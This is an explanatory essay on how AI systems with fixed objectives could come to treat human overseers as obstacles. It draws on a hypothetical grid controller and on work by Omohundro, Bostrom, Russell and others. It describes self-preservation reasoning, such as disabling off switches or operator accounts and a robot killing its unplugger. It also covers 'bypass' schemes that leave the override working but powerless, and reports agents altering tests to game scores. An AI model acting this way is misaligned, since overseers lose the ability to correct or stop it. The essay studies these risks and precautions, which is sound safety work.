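# When automated systems pursue fixed objectives without human override: how people become obstacles, how oversight is lost, and what precautions exist

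## Automated decisions, enforcement and the human override

Banks, hospitals, power companies and armies use software to make decisions that people used to make, and some of that software now carries out its decisions too. Such software can cause harm by making errors. AI safety researchers also worry that a system pursuing an objective may act against the people who can interrupt it, because an interruption would lower its chance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, traces this worry back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It also describes sharp disagreement among experts. Some think that AI systems beyond human control could plausibly cause human extinction, while others expect that AI will never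 acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

Suppose a city installs a controller on its electricity grid and gives it one task, to keep the load (the power all customers together draw at a given moment) below 900 megawatts. The controller can cut supply to households, district by district, and operators in a control room can suspend the controller.

### From prediction to enforcement

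At four in the afternoon, the hypothetical controller could do any of four things. It could predict that demand will reach 940 megawatts by six. It could recommend districts to disconnect by showing the operators a list. It could decide to disconnect the northern district, with no person making the choice. It could enforce that decision by opening the switches and cutting the district's power. A wrong prediction harms nobody until somebody relies on it, and a wrong decision may still wait in a queue where an operator can cancel it. Once the switches open, people have already lost power and the operators have to restore it.

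Enforcement means acting on the world or on people to make sure an objective is met. Tondapu, who heads a software firm, argues in the opinion piece *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* that an AI system that flags a suspicious bank transaction informs someone, while one that can freeze the account exercises authority. The two systems may run the same software and differ only in their permissions. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* applies the same test to office work, where a system may be safe to use for spotting an error in an invoice but unfit to change the supplier's payment details. A system's skill is therefore a poor guide to its authority. Even a mediocre forecasting program can black out a district if it has access to the power switches, whereas an excellent one that only prints a daily forecast cannot.

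An override is a person's power to stop, reverse or redirect a system. In August 2022, 22,000 customers of the Colorado utility Xcel could not change the settings of their smart thermostats for hours during what the company called an energy emergency, according to the local television station Denver7. This is close to the invented controller's household cuts. The customers had joined the company's thermostat scheme voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and could normally override it. 10News quotes a company vice president who said this was the first time in six years that customers could not do so, and who blamed an unexpected outage, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. One customer said he had no idea that the company could lock him out.

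The Colorado lockout involved no AI, but the argument about obstacles concerns learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. An engineer could write the invented controller as a rule: above 890 megawatts, disconnect the districts in this order. She could also run a program through millions of simulated days, score it well for every hour under the limit and badly for every hour over it, and adjust it until the scores are high. Nobody would then have written down an order of districts, or be able to find one just by reading the code. Developers of today's general-purpose models are in a similar position because, as Bengio and colleagues note, they cannot fully predict or control the behaviour that training produces.

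A system's objective is whatever its choices tend to bring about, whether its designers wrote that objective or the system acquired it in training. An acquired objective can differ from the written one. If the simulated days rewarded a low reading on the load meter, the invented controller may have acquired the objective of a low reading, which is not quite the same as a low load. An objective is fixed when the system treats it as settled and does not use human interventions as evidence about what it should be doing. If an operator reconnects the northern district, a controller with a fixed objective registers only the added load. OpenMind's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes instead that systems be uncertain about what people want. Such a system could take the reconnection as evidence that the cut was a mistake.

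The remaining term, agent, has no agreed meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's on language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Both fit a plain definition of an agent as a system that chooses a series of actions toward a goal, using tools or machines, with little step-by-step instruction. The invented controller qualifies if it plans a whole evening of cuts and reconnections without asking anyone. Being an agent is also a matter of degree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that a system gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become rarer or weaker, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) holds that people cede more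 control with each step up the scale. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that a person is in the loop with a chatbot, whereas an agent may work on a problem for hours or days.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A person can occupy one of three positions relative to it.

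- A person in the loop must approve each action. A program drafts replies to customers, for instance, and an employee reads each one before pressing "send".
- A person on the loop watches and can intervene. A driver does this while the car keeps itself in its lane.
- When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. Trading programs buy and sell shares at such speed that people are simply too slow to respond, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*.

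Much of this vocabulary is used in debates about weapons, where writers define "out of the loop" differently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the US Department of Defense, uses it to mean that humans are altogether absent. Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervises it but the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. The broader definition suits the question of override better. If an operator of the invented grid has four seconds to veto a cut but needs a minute to understand it, she is out of the loop even though she is at her desk watching the screen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the general point that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

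A human's position in the loop also depends on the kind of action, not on the machine as a whole. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, warns that claims about human involvement mislead unless the speaker specifies which loop is meant. The operators of the invented grid might approve every cut to a hospital by hand, monitor the household cuts, and have no part in the switching that protects transformers within a fraction of a second. A city official's assurance that there was "a human in the loop" would then be true only of the hospital cuts.

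None of this makes delegation wrong in itself. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, pointed out to Conn that a person who controls a walking robot does not decide where each foot lands, but accepts that the machine will make those choices as long as they do not conflict with a higher command. The argument about people becoming obstacles concerns what happens to that higher command.

### What makes the risk long-term

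Suppose the hypothetical controller disconnects the northern district on an evening when demand was already falling. Food spoils, and a man who depends on a home ventilator ends up in hospital. Residents complain, the operators restore power, the city pays compensation and engineers change the controller. The harm may be serious, and permanent for the man, but people can still correct the system.

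Now suppose that the operators press "suspend" and the cuts go on. Entering a new limit has no effect, the engineers cannot get into the software, and the city's staff no longer know how to run the grid without it. Each evening's cut might do less damage than the one in the first story. Residents can still complain, but nobody who hears them can change the outcome. "Long-term" refers to this lasting loss of people's ability to correct the system, which could begin as soon as next week and continue for generations.

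Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence, distinguishes four levels of failure: a wrong recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention, and a system that no one can bring back under control. In the invented city, the first is a bad list of districts, the second is a cut that the controller had no permission to make, and the third is a suspend button that does not work that night. Only the fourth is long-term in the sense used here, although a failed intervention could clearly lead to it.

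Researchers and officials call the upper levels "loss of control", but they disagree about where it begins. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, which describes the panel's first report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it similarly, as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. One night with a broken suspend button could meet the first two definitions but would fall well short of the third. Part of the problem, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026),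 is that much of the literature never defines being in control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to bring order to these definitions by placing scenarios on two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From these they derive three degrees:

- "deviation", which does some harm and is relatively easy to contain;
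- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The second story of the invented grid doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three, because the harm on any one evening is modest and nobody can end it, yet it is the clearest case of a lost override. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accommodates it better, because it bases its classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" and accepts that outcomes from which nobody can regain control will vary in severity while remaining locked in indefinitely.

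*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. The argument about people becoming obstacles describes active loss. Passive loss can make active loss easier, since a city that has let its operators go has fewer people left to notice if the controller resists them.

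### The argument in five steps

Put as briefly as possible, with the invented controller as illustration, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system's objective omits things that people value. The load limit contains nothing about the man on the ventilator.
2. The system pursues the objective over time, so it selects actions now for their effects later. The controller prepares in the afternoon for the evening peak.
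3. People can interrupt the system. The operators can suspend it.
4. An interruption lowers the system's expected success. With the controller suspended, the load is more likely to pass 900 megawatts.
5. Nobody can stop the system from acting on that. If the controller can disable the operators' accounts before the peak, no person or safeguard prevents it from doing so.

If all five hold, keeping people from interrupting the system raises its expected success. The operators then become obstacles, meaning people whose presence or actions lower the system's expected success. An operator can be an obstacle without being hostile to the system or even knowing that it is running.

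Steps 3 and 5 are consistent because they concern different acts. In step 3 the operators have a working suspend button, and in step 5 nobody can prevent the controller from disabling it. If a second, independent switch were beyond the controller's reach, step 5 would not hold for that grid, even if the other four steps did.

The steps do not mention anger, ambition or a wish to survive. Words such as "pursue" and "treat" describe which actions a system selects and what follows from them, as when someone says a chess program is attacking a queen. Bengio and colleagues likewise define deception and the evasion of oversight only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) compares AI systems to the fairy-tale genie, which grants wishes literally and without malice. The commentary also calls obedience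 a greater danger than rebellion. A comparison with fiction can't establish that, but the point about malice does not depend on it. Tondapu lists what a system needs to become difficult to control: an objective, access to useful systems, permission to act, and enough autonomy to keep going. The invented controller has all four once the city connects it to the switches.

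## What a fixed objective leaves out

### Rules, constraints and objectives

A rule specifies what to do in a given situation. For example, the invented grid controller disconnects districts in a fixed order when the load exceeds 890 megawatts. A constraint forbids certain actions, such as cutting power to a hospital, whatever they might achieve, but it doesn't specify what to do instead. An objective ranks outcomes and leaves the system to find the actions. If the objective is to keep the load below 900 megawatts, the controller could cut off households, raise the price at six o'clock or arrange for the steelworks to close early. Engineers use objectives because the system may find a method they hadn't thought of, but it may also be one they would have forbidden.

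A system with a fixed objective learns nothing about its task when a person intervenes. If an operator cancels a power cut to a street with a care home, the controller cuts power elsewhere to make up the difference, or tries the same street again an hour later. The objective counts as fixed even if engineers set a new limit every month, because the controller pursues each limit in the same way until they change it.

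*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds that a system with no doubt about its goal might still allow for errors in how it pursues that goal, in which case a human stop would be useful to it. Clark therefore counts an objective as settled only if the system sees no value in an override, either as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its own mistakes. Fewer systems will meet this definition than the word "fixed" might suggest.

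The alternative is to make the system uncertain about its objective. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes two formal ways to do this. The system could rank some pairs of outcomes and treat others as incomparable, or it could assign a probability, say 70%, to one outcome being better than another. In the first case, the system still needs a way to respond when it can't rank two outcomes. Eckersley's options include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and he concedes that none is ideal.

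### From Wiener's bottle factory to Russell's "standard model"

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem when learning machines could do little more than play board games. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a checkers program could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, where unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

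Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because its actions are too fast and irrevocable, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". An owner who checked the warehouse every Friday could notice a wrong purpose and correct it before going bankrupt.

Stuart Russell turned this warning about particular machines into a criticism of his whole field. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. According to the book extract in IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, people cannot specify the objective completely and correctly, nor can they anticipate the harm that a far more capable machine would do with a wrong one. The extract's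 present-day example is social media, where algorithms learn to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell grants that the standard model has been increasingly successful but expects it to become untenable as systems move into real-world applications. A chess program can have a complete objective because winning is all that anyone wants from it, but people want too many things from a city's grid to specify them all.

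Engineers routinely revise objectives and will continue to do so, but this corrects a flawed objective only if they notice the problem early enough and the system lets them make the change. How much damage an uncorrected objective could do in the meantime is partly a mathematical question.

### What optimising an incomplete objective costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but a shared limit on resources keeps them from all rising forever. The robot changes the world bit by bit, and its score eventually approaches the maximum the limit allows.

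If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above that level, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

An invented example shows how people are affected when an objective omits something they value. Two things matter to them, *a* and *b*, and the total of the two cannot exceed 100. Their combined value is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The designers score the system only on *a*.

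| *a* | *b* | Value to people | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 6.44 | Starting point, with 50 units unused |
| 75 | 25 | 7.54 | The system has put the unused units into *a* |
| 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.44 | Transfers from *b* have wiped out the gain |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | People are worse off than at the start |

As *b* approaches zero, value falls without limit, while the system's score keeps rising towards 100. The early results would also mislead observers, because the system does only good until *a* reaches 75. A city that judged it on that period would probably extend its contract. The system never reaches the best possible split, 50 and 50, which has a value of 7.82.

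Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which such a decline is certain. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any given level, however low. Both conditions matter in the invented case. If value were *a* + *b*, moving units from *b* to *a* would not reduce value, which would climb from 50 to 100 and stay there. If instead a law kept *b* at 10 or more, the system would stop at *a* = 90 and *b* = 10, with a value of 6.80, still higher than at the start.

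The model also assumes that increasing any attribute always uses up shared resources. In practice, the attributes an objective omits sometimes support the ones it includes, as when a company's output falls because it has exhausted its staff. A system that looked far enough ahead would then preserve some of what its objective leaves out. The theorem also describes where unlimited optimisation leads but not how long it takes to get there, and a system that people switch off at *a* = 75 has only helped them.

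In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, overall value commonly rises and then falls. They simulated a system that recommends content for designers who care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing. For every pair of these they used as the objective, overall value eventually became negative. The pattern is less uniform outside the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how true quality changes as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger and found four possibilities: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning.

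Adding *b* to the score works when there are only two attributes, but Eckersley doubts that it works in general, because some values are hard to combine into a single ranking even when none has been left out. He cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that any complete ranking of populations of different sizes implies at least one of six troubling conclusions, for instance that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. Few systems will ever rank populations, but hospital software that allocates doctors' time has to trade length of life against quality of life, and Eckersley argues that the same kind of conflict arises there.

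### Two routes to a wrong objective

A learned system can end up with the wrong objective because its reward, the score used to adjust it during training, is wrong, but this can also happen when the reward is right.

Reward misspecification means the designers reward something other than what they want. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, trace two kinds of accident to it: side effects, where the system damages something the reward does not mention, and reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing the job. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, produced an example with a simulated hopping robot. The robot's task was to stay up and travel forward, but Carey rewarded its average forward lean, which correlates with forward movement in a robot that already hops well. The trained robot leaned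 forward and fell over.

Carey deliberately chose a bad reward, so the experiment can't show how often designers choose one by accident. He also cites an unplanned case, in which a system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points went round in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished the race.

A reward function can mislead a system even when it rewards the real goal generously. An instrumental goal is one pursued only because it helps to reach another goal, and designers may be tempted to give it a small reward as a sign of progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world where reaching the real goal brings a large reward, followed by a long stretch with none. If the intermediate step brings even a small reward, the policy with the highest average score stays at that step permanently. The example depends on the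 real goal being hard to return to.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training and then pursues it in new conditions where it no longer fits. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with the video game CoinRun, where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The reward was correct, because the system earned it only by getting the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character often ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles skilfully. The system had learned something closer to "go right" than "get the coin". Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

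The remedies differ as well. Suppose the invented controller's reward depends on the true load, as the city intends, but households cause the evening peak in every simulated day. The controller might learn the objective of keeping household demand low, and keep cutting off homes when a new factory causes the peak. Rewriting the reward wouldn't help, because the reward was already correct. The engineers would need to add simulated days with other kinds of peak, which they would have to think of in advance.

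### Whether trained systems have objectives

All of this assumes that a trained system pursues something. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes one common version of this assumption, that a system trained by reward must seek reward. He points out that training uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The system need not represent the reward, let alone aim at it. If the invented controller never tampered with its score during training, then training never strengthened tampering, however many points tampering would have earned.

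Turner's argument is sound but limited. CoinRun fits it, because the character ran past the only source of reward in the game. But CoinRun also shows why the argument is only partly reassuring, since a system that doesn't seek reward may still seek something else that nobody chose. The argument also applies less well to software that searches for a high score while it is running. In best-of-N, for example, a language model writes several answers, a second model called the reward model scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score, so the score is the target by design. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent language-model agents had cheated on some of its tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. That looks like pursuit of a score, but it could equally be a habit that training reinforced, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which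 it is.

Some theorists give a different argument for the same assumption. They say any sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, because otherwise others could exploit it. For example, if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could keep charging it a small fee for each swap until it had no money left. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that this argument fails. Exploitability is a poor basis for the prediction, because an agent can have no single measure to maximise and still protect itself. If it cannot rank some pairs of options, it can refuse any swap that leaves it with something worse than it has already turned down.

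The assumption also risks being true by definition, because any sequence of actions maximises *some* function, such as one that gives full marks only to that sequence. Clark, who relies on the idea of goal-directed agents, acknowledges part of this problem: the formal measures show that behaviour is close to maximising some candidate objective, not that the objective is the system's own. He replies that his argument needs only *some* objective that takes time to achieve. That leaves open whether the system treats the objective as settled. Clark says that how common such systems are is disputed, and that no one has tested whether any system is settled about its own competence.

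Supporters of the broader argument reply, more practically, that companies want agents that finish long tasks despite setbacks, and so train and select for behaviour that keeps returning to one outcome. This behaviour doesn't require perfect consistency. A chess program that occasionally blunders still chooses moves that tend to beat its opponent.

The evidence on language-model agents seems to support a narrower claim than either side usually makes. The same model will book a flight in one session and correct a spreadsheet in the next, so it is hard to name one objective behind everything it does. Its goal normally comes from its instructions, and a new message from the user normally changes it. But people can still become obstacles if an agent's objective stays fixed for the length of a task and the agent works around interruptions instead of learning from them. Whether an agent does this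 has to be tested task by task.

### Limiting how hard a system pursues its objective

If nobody can write a complete objective, a designer might at least stop the system from pursuing an incomplete one to its extreme. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser for this purpose at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

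A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action if, for example, a competent person were choosing. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks from them at random:

Q(x) = D(x) / q if action x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

With q = 1 the system simply imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the top-scoring action. (Actions that tie at the cut-off need a further rule, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supplies one that shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to D.)

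Quantilisers are appealing because they make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, so the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times the expected harm from imitation, whatever the harm consists of. If operators do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

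The main weakness is D, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. In the invented case of *a* and *b*, the outcome depends heavily on that distribution. Suppose people's past choices used all 100 units, with *a* spread evenly between 40 and 60. A quantiliser that takes the top tenth by *a* then picks values from 58 to 60, and people get about 7.8, close to the best possible. If *a* had instead ranged evenly from 25 to 99, the same quantiliser would pick values above 91.6, which are the choices that neglect *b* most, and people would get between 4.60 and 6.65.

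The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If harm depends on a combination of choices and the system quantilises each one separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 1/8, a harmful pair of choices can be 64 times as likely as under D, and a grid controller may make hundreds of choices in an evening.

Carey worked out that a quantiliser gives the best guarantee when the demonstrations are adequate and the score may overstate how well an action serves people by any amount but understate it only up to a limit. In other cases, plain imitation or plain optimisation gives a better guarantee. In his experiments, quantilisers beat the fully optimising system on all three simulated tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where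 the theory's guarantee applied. Carey's quantilisers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the ideal formula, which may partly explain the mixed results.

Recent work on best-of-N shows the same trade-off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that taking the top-scored answer can fail when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers, because the top-scored answer may not be typical. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer selection method on models that control robots. The software drew 75 candidate actions and spread its choice over several high-scoring ones, much as a quantiliser would. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The softer method raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at some settings, but most of that gain disappeared at a very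 soft setting.

Penalties on side effects take the other approach. They let the system optimise fully but charge it for changing the world:

penalised score = R(x) − λ · d(x).

Here R(x) is the ordinary score for action x, d(x) measures how far the world ends up from some baseline, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) hoped to define low impact so generally that even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world extensively. In their proposal, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it, the baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had never existed.

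In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this idea works if the system must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, because each gain in its score is then a gain for people. In the invented case, *b* stays at 25 and the system stops at *a* = 75, with a value of 7.54. But the designers omitted *b* because they hadn't thought of it or couldn't measure it, so they can hardly tell the system to protect it. They have to penalise change in general and hope that this covers *b*.

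It is hard to choose the size of a general penalty. Suppose the invented system loses λ points for every unit of change in either *a* or *b* from the starting point. Using a spare unit to raise *a* gains 1 point and loses λ, while taking a unit from *b* to raise *a* gains 1 point and loses 2λ. If λ is below 0.5, the system drains *b* as before. If λ is above 1, it does nothing. It stops at 75 and 25 only when λ is between those figures, and designers who don't know about *b* have no obvious way to find that range. The choice of baseline also causes trouble. If the whole grid would otherwise fail one evening, the invented controller's most useful act is to prevent the blackout, but a penalty measured against a world without the controller counts that as an enormous impact.

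Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people change the objective as the system works. At *a* = 75 and *b* = 25, an extra unit of *b* is worth more than an extra unit of *a*, so people could switch the score to *b* and let the system work until both reach 50. Their proof requires that the system waste nothing and that it change the world slowly enough for people to react between updates. They point out that it also requires that the system not interfere with people changing its objective.

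## How a person becomes an obstacle

A system can resist correction even if nobody programmed it to. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these helps it play more or better chess. He called such tendencies "drives" and expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have them unless something explicitly counteracted them.

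In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, it will understand that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so disabling its off switch becomes a step towards getting the coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that Russell hedges by expecting this behaviour given "more or less" any definite objective, which leaves room for exceptions.

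In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because reaching them would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His examples are staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He disliked calling these "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and nobody would say that people who file tax returns have a drive to do so. Theorists have since tried to prove versions of the thesis, with disputed results.

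The thesis describes what happens by default. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that a step has to be more useful than every alternative, not just more useful than doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but you won't buy it if somebody else is selling one for $400. Similarly, disabling the off switch has to be better than every other way of getting the coffee, including fetching it quickly before anyone thinks of intervening.

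### Five premises

The argument that a system's objective will lead it to act against people requires five premises. The grid controller example introduced the first three, and the coffee robot can illustrate the other two.

1. The objective takes time to achieve.
2. People can interrupt the system.
3. An interruption would probably reduce the system's success.
4. The system represents these facts. Something in its software connects the off switch with the missing coffee and influences which action it selects.
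5. The system has some way to make an interruption less likely, at an acceptable price. It could lock the cover over the switch, for example, or take a route its owner doesn't know.

Given the first three premises, the robot would do better if its owner were less likely to press the switch. This can affect the robot's plans only if its software registers the connection. Even then, if the robot has no worthwhile way to make interruption less likely, the risk is, in Clark's phrase, "a regret, not a plan". The third premise can also fail, since a system that expected people to catch its mistakes would count some interruptions as help.

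In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro supposes that the chess robot expects its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot then acquires the goal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", because nothing in its objective counts against murder. Accounts of the argument often omit that attacking the roboticist could still reduce how much chess the robot gets to play. The robot may lose the fight, and if it wins, other people will come to unplug it. Killing the roboticist follows only if it leads to more chess than the alternatives, one of which is to keep playing and accept the risk of being unplugged.

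### Override, resources and side effects

A person can become an obstacle to a system by being able to override it, by using something it could use, or by being in a place its side effects reach. In the invented city, the operators can suspend the grid controller, the steelworks draws 60 megawatts that count towards the limit, and the man on the ventilator lives in a district that the controller disconnects.

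Only the operators' case requires the system to reason about human choices, because acting against them takes some prediction of when they would press the button and what would make them less likely to press it. The controller could disconnect the steelworks without any information that people work there, because the factory appears in its calculation only as a quantity of load. The man doesn't appear in the calculation, and he isn't strictly an obstacle, since one ventilator makes almost no difference to a city's load. He may become one if his complaint leads the operators to suspend the controller.

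Keeping a system ignorant of its off switch would therefore protect the operators from it, but not the steelworkers or the man. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in a footnote, saying that human beings might be potential threats to a superintelligent agent but are certainly physical resources. Omohundro lists ways a system might obtain resources that others hold, ranging from trade to manipulation, theft and murder. The system's choice would again depend on how much each would set back its objective.

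*Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that people could build rival systems, and that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which others make few or no relevant decisions. Both points concern human choices, so they extend the operators' case. They also assume a system capable enough to act against people with little effort. The invented controller can open switches and perhaps lock some accounts, but it can't use most of the strategies Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as building its own factories.

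### Cases that test the premises

Omohundro's argument does not apply to an ordinary chess program. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that such a program's goal has no meaning outside the search space people defined for it. With more computing power it will examine more chess positions, but none of those positions contains an off switch. This is correct, so the fourth premise fails for such a program. The post also concedes that a program with a wider range of actions could find the tactics Omohundro describes. For example, a military drone that can identify and kill combatants might, if taught chess, kill its opponent. Omohundro was already assuming more than a chess program. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he refers to systems with at least some ability to model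 the future effects of their actions. The two sides disagree mostly about which machines the argument covers.

A learned system might also behave as if it represented its off switch when it doesn't. Arbital describes how this could happen with computing power when programmers add more of it, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour came before the addition. Similarly, if operators suspended the invented controller whenever a certain alarm sounded during its simulated days, training could strengthen a habit of keeping that alarm quiet, even if the controller never predicted what the operators would do.

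Today's language models can state the reasoning explicitly. Clark gave eight models from eight developers an abstract description of an agent with a settled goal and a human override, and asked what followed. In a pilot, three of the eight did not conclude that the agent had reason to reduce interruptions, because the description placed the override outside the agent's control and so left out the fifth premise. Clark then changed the wording so that the agent could affect how likely people were to use the override, and collected 79 answers. Six of the eight models concluded in most of their answers that interruptions lower the agent's success whatever its goal is, so it has reason to make them less likely. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because a single AI model scored the answers and could see which model had written each one. The test suggests that current systems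 can work out the argument when asked about an abstract agent, but it did not examine whether they would act on it during a task.

The first premise is weaker for a task that takes only seconds. If people interrupt a system about once a day, the chance that they do so during a two-second task is roughly 1 in 43,000, so almost no precaution would be worth the effort. But this holds only if the objective ends with the task, and a system may have reason to continue after a person would consider the task finished. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, test them against the specification and then test the tests, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only when checking had some downside or a better action was available.

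Delegation is harder to classify. If the coffee robot phones the café and pays for a delivery, the coffee arrives even if the owner switches the robot off a minute later. Clark excludes such goals from his argument because they take time but don't require the system to keep running. Bostrom observes that software can copy itself exactly, so the survival of any one copy may matter little to it compared with preserving its final goal. Omohundro thinks that a system with copies would still usually protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

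Delegation can also replace one obstacle with another. Suppose the hypothetical controller writes a month of power cuts into timers in the district switches. Suspending the controller no longer stops the cuts, so it has no reason to prevent the operators from suspending it. The person in its way is now the technician who can reset the timers. Clark uses the term "bypass" for arrangements like this, in which the override still works but no longer controls anything. A bypass is likely to attract less attention than an attack on the people who hold the override.

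Conitzer's exception to Russell's rule is an AI whose main goal is its own shutdown. It has no reason to protect itself from the off switch, but it does have a reason to get past anyone who keeps it running. Conitzer worries that it might first make major changes to the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds.

### What an interruption is worth

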